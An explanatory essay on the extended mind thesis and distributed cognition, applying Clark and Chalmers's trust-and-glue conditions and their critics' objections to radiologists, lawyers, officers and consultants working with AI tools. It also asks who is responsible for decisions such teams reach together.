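# The extended mind and human-AI teams: who is responsible for shared decisions

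## What do the extended mind thesis and distributed cognition say?

The extended mind thesis, proposed by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in 1998, is the claim that things outside a person's body, such as a notebook or a computer program, can be literal parts of that person's thinking, not only aids to it. Distributed cognition is a related idea from cognitive science, where Edwin Hutchins and others study a group of people and their tools as one system that processes information. Both ideas are older than the AI systems that doctors, lawyers and soldiers now consult before they decide. They have become important in practice because a person and a machine can now reach a decision that neither would have reached alone, and someone has to be responsible for it.

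Breast screening gives an everyday example. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed twelve German screening sites where radiologists could choose to read with AI software. Two radiologists read every woman's mammograms independently. A radiologist using the software first reads the images without any marks on them. If she finds them unsuspicious and the software rates them highly suspicious, an alert appears with a mark over the region in question, and she has to look again and accept or reject the suggestion. Among 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with the software, the alert appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have breast cancer. (The other reader might have caught some of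 the 204 anyway.)

In one of those 204 cases, the radiologist saw nothing wrong in the images, then looked again because of the software's alert and changed her mind. The judgement that the woman being screened may have cancer could be the radiologist's, since she was free to reject the alert, and radiologists accepted only about half of the alerts they saw. It could also belong to the radiologist and the software together, since the alert led her to reconsider. Or it could belong to the whole screening site, because at least three radiologists still have to confer before anyone recalls the woman for tests.

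### Rotating shapes in Tetris

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) begins with a person who looks at a geometric shape on a screen and has to say whether it would fit into a socket. In the first version of the task, she imagines the shape turning. In the second, she can either imagine it turning or press a button that turns it on the screen, which is faster. In the third, set in a cyberpunk future, she can use either her ordinary imagination or a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer would.

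Most people will grant that turning the shape with the implant is thinking, just as imagining it turn is. The button does the same computational job as the implant, with the work split between person and computer. The button is outside the skull, but that can't show that using it isn't thinking, because the dispute is about whether thinking ends at the skull. Clark and Chalmers find no other difference that would justify calling the use of the implant thinking but not the use of the button.

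The version with the button exists as the video game Tetris, in which players steer falling shapes into gaps. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, put the time for a quarter turn on the screen at about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button. Clark and Chalmers give about 1,000 milliseconds for the same turn in the imagination. Kirsh and Maglio's own estimate was 800 to 1,200, from a pilot test with three players. That makes the figure rough, but imagining the turn would still be slower even if the estimate were off by a good deal.

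The players' reasons for pressing the button matter more to the argument than the speed. They turned pieces more often than placing them required, and sometimes before the whole piece had come into view. They did this most when neither the outline nor the column of the visible part gave any clue to which shape was coming. Turning a piece exposed its hidden part 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would have, so the players were pressing the button to find out which shape was coming. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, meaning a physical act whose main function is to make a mental task easier, faster or more reliable. They contrast it with a pragmatic action, which brings a physical goal closer.

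Clark and Chalmers argue more generally that if an outside process would count as thinking were it to happen in the head, it counts as thinking where it is. Philosophers now call this the parity principle. The test is whether people would accept the process as thinking if they didn't know where it took place, so the process need not resemble what neurons do. If the radiologist had taken her second look because of her own doubt about a half-noticed asymmetry, that doubt would count as part of her reading of the image. By parity, the software's mark is at least a candidate for being part of her reading too.

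Clark and Chalmers add to this principle the idea of a coupled system, in which person and tool each continually shape what the other does next. Every part of the system plays a causal role in the present, and removing the tool lowers performance just as removing part of the brain would. This separates their view from an older one, due to Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, on which the content of a person's thoughts about water depends partly on which liquid she has dealt with in the past. Which liquid it was makes no difference to her next movement, whereas the Tetris button immediately affects what the player does.

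Clark and Chalmers consider the objection that an external tool can always be taken away, while real thinking is whatever a person carries into any situation. They agree that the brain is a portable set of abilities that deserves study as such. But they answer that the objection supports requiring reliable coupling between person and tool, and a tool outside the body can be reliable too. A pocket calculator qualifies if it is there whenever its owner needs it. Occasional absence doesn't disqualify it, since brains also lose capacities temporarily in sleep or drunkenness. How often a real tool is missing when its user needs it is an empirical question.

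### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers use a story about two museum-goers to argue that beliefs, as well as processing, can extend beyond the brain. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down what he learns and looking it up when he needs it. He hears of the same exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks there.

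Inga surely believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Most beliefs are stored in memory until they are needed. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also had the belief before he opened his notebook, because the entry does for him what the memory does for her. Inga walks to 53rd Street because she wants to see the exhibition and believes the museum is there, and they explain Otto's walk in the same way. They reject as "one step too many" a longer explanation in which Otto believes only that the museum is at the address in his notebook. The notebook would then have to appear in the explanation of nearly everything he does, and mentioning it would add nothing.

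They also imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto inside the skin, who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake and so walks there. If beliefs explain where people walk, the two men believe different things although nothing inside them differs.

Clark and Chalmers spend much of the rest of the argument dismissing differences between Otto and Inga that they consider shallow. Otto's notebook could be stolen, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, but Inga can't use her beliefs while she sleeps either, and she still has them. Otto has to look at a page while Inga simply remembers, but the robot in the *Terminator* films sees his memories displayed before his eyes, and they still guide him. Clark and Chalmers argue that the word "belief" ought to cover Otto's case, whether or not ordinary usage does, because the wider notion is more unified and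 explains more. Critics can therefore resist the argument by showing that the wider notion explains less, and much of the later dispute has taken this form.

If notebooks can hold beliefs, something has to stop the thesis from crediting everyone with the contents of the nearest library. Clark and Chalmers therefore pick out the features that make Otto's case a clear one, which later came to be the trust-and-glue conditions:

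- **Constant use.** Where the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he finds there as soon as he finds it.
- **Past endorsement.** He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers regard past endorsement as an arguable condition for belief, since people may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever having endorsed them. If endorsement isn't required, a person who constantly consults and trusts a device may count as already believing things in it that she has never read, whereas requiring it means that nothing a device newly produces can be a belief its user already had. The conditions can also be met to different degrees. In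 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of them unless the user was unusually reliant, skilled and trusting, but that certain files on a person's own computer might qualify. They allow that in-between cases may have no definite answer.

The tests on the list suit stored beliefs. A button that rotates Tetris pieces contains no entries for anyone to endorse, so for live processes like this the argument relies on parity and reliable coupling. A tool that both stores and processes information, as many AI systems do, has to be judged by both sets of tests.

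The conditions do not require the store to be an object. Clark and Chalmers suggest that in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs may serve the other as the notebook serves Otto. The waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a regular customer's beliefs about her favourite meals, and a secretary, an accountant or a collaborator might hold other beliefs. Clark and Chalmers look for a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility, and they see language as the main link between people. These examples are closer to modern AI than the notebook is, because an accountant can reply and sometimes makes mistakes of her own. Clark and Chalmers do not discuss who is to blame for those mistakes.

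At the end of the paper, Clark and Chalmers suggest that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, it is also part of Otto, so interfering with someone's environment may in some cases have the same moral significance as interfering with their person. They give no argument for this beyond the thesis itself. If they are right, tearing pages out of Otto's notebook would be more like damaging his memory than stealing from him.

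### Chalmers's sharper statement

The obvious reconstruction of the extended mind thesis is that a person's mental states and processes can consist partly of things outside the person, when those things play the right role in driving the person's thinking. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers admits that this version fails and that he and Clark never stated one official thesis. A footnote on the first page of their 1998 paper lists them in order of how strongly they believe its central thesis, with Chalmers second, but he still says he is very sympathetic to the idea.

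The philosopher Katalin Farkas objected in 2012 that this reconstructed wording is too weak to be interesting, and one of Clark's examples shows why. A woman called Diva suffers slight brain damage and can no longer do simple division. A silicon circuit outside her head, linked to her brain by wires or radio, takes over the missing step, and she divides as before. Under the reconstructed wording, Diva's mind extends beyond her body. But Frederick Adams, Kenneth Aizawa and Robert Rupert, the most persistent opponents of the extended mind thesis, agree that it does, so the wording doesn't capture what they dispute.

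Chalmers decides against limiting the thesis to existing technology, because its truth would then change as new products appeared. His colleague Ned Block likes to say that the thesis was false in 1995, when Clark and Chalmers wrote the paper, and has since become true because of smartphones. Chalmers instead distinguishes the cases by how the person interacts with the outside thing. Otto sees his notebook and writes in it, and the Tetris player watches the screen and presses a key, but Diva's circuit works below the level of anything she perceives or does. The revised thesis says that a person's cognitive processes and mental states can consist partly of outside things in virtue of the person's sensorimotor interaction with them, meaning interaction through the senses and movement. Chalmers first writes "perception and action", but prefers "sensorimotor" because the 1998 paper had suggested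 that Otto's glance at the page isn't really perception, and he wants to avoid that dispute.

Chalmers points out that the revision makes the thesis harder to accept, since the strongest objection he knows is that the mind stops at perception and action. The revision also determines which AI tools the thesis could cover. A radiologist who sees a mark and clicks, or a lawyer who reads a draft and types a correction, uses the software through eyes and hands, as Otto uses his notebook. By contrast, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which an AI program scored mammograms as a third reader while the radiologists read them without seeing its results. A high enough score sent the examination to the consensus conference whether or not a radiologist had picked it out. No radiologist interacted with the program while reading, so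 under the revised thesis it was not part of any radiologist's reading.

Chalmers does not think that consciousness extends in the same way. He suggests that consciousness requires information that is more directly available than information in a notebook, which has to travel from the page to the eye to the brain before it can guide action. A person can therefore accept the extended mind thesis without believing that a notebook or a program is aware of anything.

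### Extended, embedded and distributed

Two other views draw on much the same examples, and people often run them together with the extended mind.

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, defends embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends very heavily on outside tools and surroundings but takes place inside the person. In his example, someone wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. He could keep a detailed inner picture of the room and compare each object with a stored image of the friend, but it takes far less effort to look for whatever is moving. Using the room this way saves him work, but he still does all the thinking. An embedded theorist can accept nearly every fact that Clark and Chalmers cite, including the Tetris timings. The two sides disagree, as Miłkowski, Clowes and colleagues (2018) also say in *From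 Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, about whether some of what looks like environment is literally part of the person's mind. Rupert thinks we should prefer embedded cognition unless the more radical view explains something that embedded cognition cannot.

Distributed cognition is a way of looking at all thinking as the product of interacting parts, whether those are brain areas, a pilot and an instrument, or a crowd. Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, points out that the extended mind thesis concerns only the episodes of thinking that cross the usual boundary of the mind, and assumes that the mind extends from a centre, either a person or a brain. In distributed cognition, a system may have one centre, several or none, and researchers find out which by tracing where information flows most densely. Hutchins acknowledges that no experiment could refute this perspective,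 because it makes no empirical claim of its own. He treats the extended mind as one hypothesis that researchers can test within it.

A queue is a simple example of the idea. The order of people in line records who arrived before whom, and anyone who leaves drops out of the record. Nobody needs to remember the order, because their positions preserve it and they share the habit of seeing the line as a queue.

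Distributed cognition changes what researchers study. In *Distributed Cognition*, Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) study the whole cockpit of an airliner or bridge of a ship, and look for memory and reasoning anywhere within it. Memory in a cockpit involves what each pilot recalls, what the pilots tell each other and how they handle the objects around them. This approach can reveal things that a study of individual minds would miss. For example, researchers found that pilots rarely think of airspeed as a number and instead read it from the needle's position on a round dial. When manufacturers replaced the dial with a digital tape, they unknowingly removed the features that pilots had been using.

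On the extended view, the software's mark on the mammogram can become part of the radiologist's own reading if the coupling is good enough, and the judgement is hers because the software's contribution is hers too. On the embedded view, the judgement is hers because she made it, with the software's help. Someone who takes the distributed view studies both readers, the software, the screen and the conference together, and treats the decision to recall the woman as their joint product. The extended and embedded views conflict, since the mark either is or isn't part of her thinking, but the distributed view is compatible with either. A researcher can study the whole screening site as a single system and still hold that the only minds in it are inside heads.

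Hutchins (2008) goes further, arguing that decisions and judgements are often better understood as properties of the distributed system than of any individual in it. He warns against crediting individuals too readily with what the system has done. This view bears directly on whose judgement the recall was, but only in a causal sense. Tracing a decision to a system explains how it came about, but does not establish that the system could deserve blame for it or that its members could escape blame.

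### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) distinguishes moral, legal and causal responsibility. Causal responsibility requires the least, since even a faulty cable can have it. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame for an action or outcome. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others and face consequences for it. Liability is the legal duty to pay or suffer punishment for a harm. One person often has moral responsibility, accountability and liability, but they can also fall on different people. Suppose a manager at a software company learns that an update has stopped cancer alerts from appearing on images from one make of scanner, and releases it anyway to meet a deadline. A careful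 radiologist, who could not have known this, clears a woman's mammogram, and a cancer that the alert would have caught is found a year later. The manager deserves the blame and the radiologist does not, but she signed the report, so she has to explain it to the patient and the hospital. The company may have to pay, since product liability law in many countries covers defective products without proof of fault.

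Suppose instead that nobody at the company knew of the defect and no reasonable test would have revealed it. The radiologist still owes the patient an explanation and the company may still owe her money, but there is no one to blame, even though blame seems due. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the term covers four different gaps. They list missing culpability separately from missing moral and public accountability, so someone may be able to explain a decision even if nobody deserves blame for it.

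## When does an AI tool count as part of its user's mind?

A person can accept the extended mind thesis and still deny that a particular tool is part of her mind. In *Memento's Revenge*, a 2010 reply to critics, Clark counts the brain implant from the Tetris example as part of the mind, but not a book in his home library. Looking things up on Google with a phone doesn't count either, because it fails the condition of automatic endorsement, which Clark explains more fully than the 1998 paper did. The user should trust what she finds about as much as a clear memory, and should not usually examine it critically, the way she would another person's opinion. Today's AI systems are as easy to reach as Google was, but their answers read much more like another person's opinion than a notebook entry does. Whether they can extend a mind therefore depends heavily on how people treat the answers.

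### Extension, collaboration and outsourcing

In *AI Extenders* (2019), Hernández-Orallo and Vold describe different ways a person and an AI tool can work together. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the person, physical or virtual, that is closely coupled to her and enables or improves her thinking. Without it, she loses all of the benefit, and she ends up worse off than before she had it if her own ability has declined in the meantime.

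Each part of the definition rules out some cases. A drug that sharpens concentration works inside the head, so it is not an extender. Someone who learns a rule of thumb from a machine still knows it when the machine is off, so she has simply learned something. Someone who hands over a whole task and collects the result later is not coupled to the tool while it works.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A for the person and E for the tool:

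- **A[E]** is a person extended by a tool. She acts as one individual, and the ability is hers.
- **A + E** is a collaboration between two parties, and the ability belongs to the pair.
- **A ← E** means that the tool has replaced the person or overridden her.
- **AE** is a person who has learned what the tool does and no longer needs it.
- **A[∅]** is the person without her tool. How well she does the task in this state is her unaided performance.

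Translation illustrates the differences between outsourcing, internalisation and extension. If someone has a program translate a text, she has outsourced the work. If she studies the result and learns some elegant phrasings, she has internalised part of what the program does. In extension, she regularly uses an interactive version, leaving the easy sentences to the program, translating the ones it is likely to get wrong herself, and correcting any output that makes no sense. Even if she knows only a little of the two languages, she will translate much better this way than she or the program could alone.

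The software could be the same in all three cases, so whether a translation program or a chatbot is part of a user's mind depends on how closely that user works with it. It also depends on the tool, since Hernández-Orallo and Vold regard E's lack of autonomy as crucial. A translation service has no goals of its own, and the user decides what it is for. The more a system sets its own intermediate goals, the more it looks like a second party, and A[E] turns into A + E. Hernández-Orallo and Vold don't say how much autonomy a tool can have before this happens.

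Hernández-Orallo and Vold accept that a person and a machine may achieve more together than separately in an ordinary collaboration, so good results alone don't show that the tool is part of the user's mind. When a tool extends the mind, it also changes how the person thinks, as when a translator learns to sort sentences by whether she or the tool should handle them.

Someone who believes in embedded cognition could accept all of this, since losing an ability when a tool disappears shows only that the ability depended on the tool. Hernández-Orallo and Vold start from the extended mind thesis, and their definition classifies ways of working without proving that thesis. They also think the parity principle fails for tools that give people wholly new abilities, because there is nothing in the brain to compare them with. This may concede too much, because people can apply the principle even to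 a process that no human brain carries out. Clark adds to the Tetris example a Martian born with machinery that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does, and he expects everyone to agree that the Martian's rotations are mental.

### Four ways of working

The trust-and-glue conditions are a stricter test, because Clark and Chalmers wrote them for beliefs. The table below applies them to four ways of working with AI:

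- A doctor examines a patient's bowel with a camera, and software draws a box around anything on the live video that may be a polyp.
- A lawyer asks a chatbot for a few paragraphs of a brief, edits them and asks for more.
- An officer receives a list of proposed targets that a machine has compiled from surveillance data, and decides which to approve.
- A consultant gives a task to an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, and receives a finished report a day later.

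The entries assume that each of these people does the job carefully. Workplaces differ, and other habits would change some of the answers.

| Way of working | Constant use | Easy access | Automatic endorsement | Past endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes on colonoscopy video | Met during the procedure, since the software checks the video throughout. Not met in rooms without it. | Met. The box appears on the screen that the doctor is already watching. | Not met. She looks at the marked spot and decides for herself, because a box can fall on a harmless fold or bubble. | Not met. The box marks tissue that she may never have seen before. |
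| Lawyer drafting with a chatbot | Met only if she rarely drafts without it. | Mostly met. She has to phrase a request and read the reply. | Not met. She checks the cases and claims before she signs. | Not met for new sentences. Met for passages that the chatbot takes from her own earlier work. |
| Officer with a target list | Met for this one kind of decision, if he always starts from the list. | Partly met. He can read the entries easily, but may not be able to see the data behind them. | Not met. He compares each entry with other intelligence. | Not met. The machine selected the entries before he saw them. |
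| Agent that works for a day | Not met. The consultant deals with it at the start and the end. | Partly met. She can open the report at once, but would need hours to follow the steps behind it. | Not met. She reviews the report as she would a colleague's. | Not met, except for instructions and files that she supplied. |

None of the four meets every condition. The boxes come closest to meeting those on use and access, and in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation they are the best candidate for A[E]. The doctor moves the camera, the software marks a spot, she moves closer, and the new view changes what the software marks next. The lawyer's work could be A[E] or A + E, depending on whether she and the chatbot build up each paragraph together or exchange whole drafts. The machine had finished searching before the officer began, so the two were not coupled during the search, even if he then decides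 with great care. The consultant has outsourced a day's work. If she redirected the agent every few minutes, she would be collaborating with it, but she would lose much of the time it was meant to save her.

### Checking and believing

All four fail the condition of automatic endorsement because the users are careful. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude that a well-used model is, strictly, "consulted, not extended". They argue that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people who use a language model should check what it tells them, since models tend to sound confident whether or not they are right.

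Suppose a second officer receives the same list and approves every entry without looking further. He meets the condition that the first officer fails, so there is a stronger case for saying that the machine's conclusions are his own beliefs. The case for counting the tool as part of its user's mind therefore gets weaker as the user gets better at using it.

This doesn't refute the extended mind thesis, which is about what thinking consists of, not how good it is. Twin Otto's belief about 51st Street was false, and people often form careless beliefs in their heads. But this is a problem for anyone who hopes the thesis will describe skilled professional work with AI.

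The example of the careful lawyer also undermines one of Clark and Chalmers's main arguments, which is that mentioning the notebook adds nothing to an explanation of Otto's walk. The lawyer looks up a case in a legal database because the chatbot cited it and she knows that chatbots sometimes cite cases that don't exist. We can't explain her search without mentioning her beliefs about the chatbot.

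The conflict also makes extension hard to measure. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that designers should treat AI as part of the user's self, and they suggest two ways to measure how closely user and AI are joined. One is mutual information, which is how much the user's decisions and the AI's decisions reveal about each other. The other is how far the user's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions. An officer who copies every yes-or-no recommendation would get the highest possible score for mutual information. Gutoreva and colleagues surely do not want that kind of partnership, since they warn against handing over judgement without reflection.

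Margondai and colleagues respond by replacing the trust-and-glue conditions with the idea of AI extenders, which doesn't require automatic endorsement. They think the important questions are then empirical ones about what the person and the tool achieve together and what happens to the person's own ability. This is sensible if the aim is to design good working practices, but it doesn't show that the careful lawyer's chatbot is part of her mind, because the definition of an extender leaves that open.

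A more ambitious response is that people check their own memories too. Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, draws on psychological research to argue that the brain's memory fails most of the conditions that Clark and Chalmers set for the notebook. People judge where a memory probably came from, using cues such as how detailed it is and how well it fits with other things they know. They also treat ease of recall as a sign of accuracy, and they reject many of the memories that come to mind. If a memory had to be accepted automatically to count as part of the mind, much of what Inga remembers would not count either.

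Michaelian therefore considers a weaker condition, which requires the person to decide whether to accept what she retrieves and to trust at least some of it. Otto still meets it, since he may decide to accept everything. The lawyer meets it too, because she keeps some of the chatbot's sentences and strikes out others.

But she would also meet the weaker condition if she were listening to a colleague down the corridor. Clark used endorsement to explain why other people are not usually part of someone's mind, because she weighs up what they tell her. The weaker condition allows weighing up, so it no longer excludes other people on that ground. This problem does not arise for Michaelian, who sets aside cases in which one person serves as another's memory. Anyone who applies his condition to AI will need another way to tell a tool from an adviser, such as Hernández-Orallo and Vold's point about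 autonomy.

Checking a chatbot also differs from checking a memory. Someone who wonders whether she locked the door can often tell something from the memory itself, such as how vivid it is. AI text tends to be fluent whether or not it is correct, so its fluency is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Self-Evaluation in AI-Assisted Cognition* (2026) repeats a warning that fast, fluent answers may encourage people to accept them without rigorous checking. The lawyer can't tell from the wording of a citation whether the case exists, so she has to look it up elsewhere, as she would with a claim from a stranger.

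Experience can narrow this difference. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's translator learns where her program tends to go wrong, and with enough practice she may suspect a sentence as quickly as she would doubt a hazy memory. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect people's awareness of their own abilities to grow to include the tool's strengths and limits. For a user like this, the comparison with memory is fairly good. But an update may change which mistakes the tool makes, leaving her suspicions out of date. Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend that certification cover times when an extender changes or stops working, as well as normal use.

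The boxes on the colonoscopy video allow a better reply, because they are part of a live process and don't store beliefs. A doctor might catch a flicker at the edge of her vision, look towards it and find nothing. She never believed that anything was there, but the flicker still played a part in her seeing. If a box appears in the same place and she looks and dismisses it, parity suggests treating the box the same way, because it guided her search even though she rejected it. By the same reasoning, the software could still have been part of the German radiologists' reading, even though they rejected about half of its alerts.

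I think this is the most promising way to reconcile checking a tool's output with counting the tool as part of the user's mind. It is much narrower than the original thesis, since a box can be part of how the doctor looks without being part of what she believes. It also requires the tool's output to arrive while she is still looking. The officer's list doesn't qualify, because the machine finished its search before he began his.

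### Text that nobody has endorsed yet

The past endorsement condition is even harder to meet, since a chatbot may have just written the sentence, leaving the user no chance to have endorsed it before. The simplest solution is to drop the condition, which Clark and Chalmers already doubted. Clark's list in *Memento's Revenge* includes only the other three conditions. Michaelian's research supports dropping it, since the brain stores information mainly for its relevance and keeps plenty that the person never believed.

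But dropping the condition has odd results for a machine that can produce new text on any subject. Suppose a chatbot writes on Monday night that the deadline for a client's claim has passed, and the lawyer reads this on Tuesday morning. Even if she always accepts what the chatbot writes, it would be strange to say that she believed on Monday that the deadline had passed. On Monday she was merely ready to believe it when she read it. Otto can be credited with his belief before he opens the notebook partly because he wrote the information there himself.

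The lawyer's case file can meet all four conditions, as Otto's notebook did, if she checks the sentence before saving it there, then consults the file constantly for the next six months and relies on what it contains. This is true even though a machine first wrote the sentence. A chatbot that searches only her own notes is an intermediate case. She has endorsed the notes but not the new sentences the chatbot makes from them, and a summary can misrepresent its sources.

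Michaelian argues that a notebook is not really memory, because it preserves records unchanged, while brains reconstruct what they recall. He thinks the extended mind thesis could survive this, since a notebook may do some other kind of cognitive work. A language model is more like a brain than a notebook is, because it composes each answer afresh. But that doesn't make it the user's memory, because it draws mostly on other people's writing and very little on the user's life.

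### Midtended cognition

*Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a category between using a tool and talking to a partner. In its opening example, someone at a conference is explaining her opinion of the philosopher Gilles Deleuze. She says he is inspiring, but can't find the word for what bothers her about his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", which is exactly the word she wanted, and she uses it to finish her sentence. The opinion is hers although the word came from someone else, and software could have suggested the same word.

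They call this midtended cognition, placing it between what a person intends from within and what she does by extending into her tools. By their definition, midtention occurs when a person and a generative system work on the same product, such as a text or a drawing, and the system's output becomes part of the person's own intentional making of it. She must also keep some sense of agency or authorship over the product.

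Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that the trust-and-glue conditions are often insufficient for generative AI because they assume that the environment produces nothing of its own. The more smoothly someone uses a notebook, the more clearly the results are hers. They question this link between smooth use and ownership with the example of a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements. The player may feel that the racket is doing exactly what she wants when it is anticipating her and changing her stroke. They compare generative AI to clay that begins to shape itself by predicting what the potter's hands will do.

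They describe these interactions along two dimensions, width and depth. Width is how much the system takes into account, from the last word typed to everything the user has ever written and read. Depth is how finely the contributions are interwoven. At the shallow end, the person and the system exchange finished products or whole paragraphs. At deeper levels they exchange single words or musical notes, and then movements that the person is hardly aware of. The deepest level would connect the system to the brain itself. Midtended cognition is in the middle, at about the level of words and movements. Jazz musicians who improvise together can reach it without any AI.

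Most use of chatbots is too shallow to qualify. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo classify typing a request and waiting for a reply as conversation, though not with a real partner, because they think that generative systems lack purposes of their own and produce text that carries the purposes of the people who wrote the training data. So the lawyer who asks for paragraphs is having something like a conversation. If her word processor suggested the next few words as she typed, and she took some and changed others, her writing could be midtended. The consultant's agent is at the shallowest level, since it hands over a finished product. On this scale, the longer an AI can work alone, the further it is from being part of the user's mind.

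This describes drafting better than the notebook example does, and it deals with past endorsement, because the writer makes a suggestion her own when she adopts it. But the definition depends on her sense of authorship, and the tennis racket example shows how unreliable that can be. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo say that people may adopt a suggestion out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work is not good enough. A writer who accepts every suggestion because she is tired may still feel like the author. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also distinguish generating something from deciding or judging, although people can decide and judge generatively too. Midtended cognition might therefore explain how a brief was written, but it doesn't establish whose judgement it was to file it.

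### Digital Andy

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argues that it is "our basic nature" to build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly include non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI. If he is right, thinking with a machine is natural, but that doesn't settle which machines become part of a person's thinking.

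Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) give a more detailed study in *ChatGPT, extended*, but they consider whether a language model, rather than its user, has an extended mind. Their example is the model inside Digital Andy, a system they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy.

Digital Andy uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it looks up relevant text and gives it to a language model along with the user's question. The builders divided 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into passages. A separate program converted each passage into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. When a user types a question, an app converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages in a database and sends them to the model in a prompt. The model was a version of GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, but the method also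 works with newer models.

Like Otto, the model can use information stored outside it, in this case in a database. To test this, Smart and colleagues asked 20 questions with and without the database. Without it, the ordinary model did not recognize Clark's term "wideware" and misread a question about Otto as one about the origins of the name. But when they told the model to impersonate Clark, it answered both questions correctly without the database, so it must have learned some of his philosophy in training.

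Smart and colleagues doubt that this overlap matters. If Inga checked the museum's address in a notebook, the notebook could still contribute even though she might have remembered the address. Someone who works out 777 times 999 on paper is using the paper even if she could have done it in her head. They look at whether the external information actually makes a difference, and they find signs that it did for Digital Andy. The same test should apply to the colonoscopy boxes. A box contributes if it draws the doctor's eye to a polyp, even one she might have found unaided, but not if she was already looking at the polyp and ignored the box.

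Smart and colleagues find it harder to answer the objection that the model never looks anything up. Otto opens his notebook himself, but in Digital Andy the app searches the database, calls the model and collects the answer. The model only receives what the app sends. They conclude that Digital Andy probably isn't an extended system, and that it would make as much sense to call the model part of the app. In a footnote, they add that the three of them disagree about how much this matters, and that the paper gives the lead author's view. The objection doesn't apply to some newer systems, in which the model itself determines when to search.

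Smart and colleagues apply this test only to machines, but it is useful for people too. The lawyer passes easily because she asks for every reply. The officer fails if the machine compiled the list without his request. The doctor doesn't ask for each box, but she decides where to point the camera. Requiring her to request every box would also exclude much of what goes on inside the head, such as noticing a flicker at the edge of her vision.

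The consultant starts her agent once, and it then decides which files to open and what to search for. By this test, the agent is a better candidate for having an extended mind than she is. Most writers on extension would resist putting a machine at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* challenges the assumption that a human must be there, but it also quotes Clark's principle that human thinking may extend into the world while the organism remains its core and "currently the most active element". While the agent works alone, the consultant is not the most active element, and she may be asleep. So even by Clark's principle, there is little reason to count that day's work as her thinking.

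## Why do critics deny that the mind extends into AI?

Many philosophers would say that the doctor who watches the colonoscopy video only thinks about what her software shows her, even though she comes closer to thinking with it than the lawyer, the officer or the consultant does. Most of these philosophers developed their objections years before today's AI chatbots appeared. They deny that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, and their arguments also apply to software. Other objections apply to AI but hardly to the notebook.

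### Coupling and constitution

Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, open with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Clark's answer, they suggest, would be that it was coupled to the mathematician. Behind the joke is this argument:

1. The evidence that the notebook is part of Otto's mind is that he is closely coupled to it. He always has it, uses it a lot and trusts it.
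2. One thing can be closely coupled to another without being part of it.
3. So the evidence doesn't show that the notebook is part of his mind.

Critics argue that being coupled to the mind does not make something part of it, and they call the mistake of assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerve cells that make a muscle contract are coupled to the muscle, but they are not part of it. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa add the example of the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip bends as the room warms, which turns on the air conditioning, and the cooler air straightens the strip again, but the bending happens only in the strip.

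Clark parodies the joke in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, printed in the same volume. He asks why one nerve cell in a monkey's visual cortex thought there was a spiral, and answers that it was coupled to the monkey. A single cell doesn't think, but it can be part of a brain that does, and Clark claims only this much for the notebook. Chalmers adds that the first premise misdescribes the argument, which rests on the parity principle and not on coupling alone.

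Adams and Aizawa accept the parity principle, but they take it to mean only that whether a process counts as thinking doesn't depend on whether it happens inside the head. The dispute is then over whether the notebook's contribution would count as thinking if it happened in the head, and they say it would not. To decide such cases, they propose a two-part "mark of the cognitive", a feature that separates thinking from everything else.

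Adams and Aizawa distinguish human memory from a notebook by what gives each its meaning and by how each works. The word "dog" means dogs because English speakers use it that way. They argue that a thought about dogs can't get its meaning by agreement, because nobody can pick out the right neurons in order to agree on what they mean. The ink in Otto's notebook has meaning only by agreement, as words do. Human memory also follows regularities that notebooks do not, such as better recall for the first and last items on a list.

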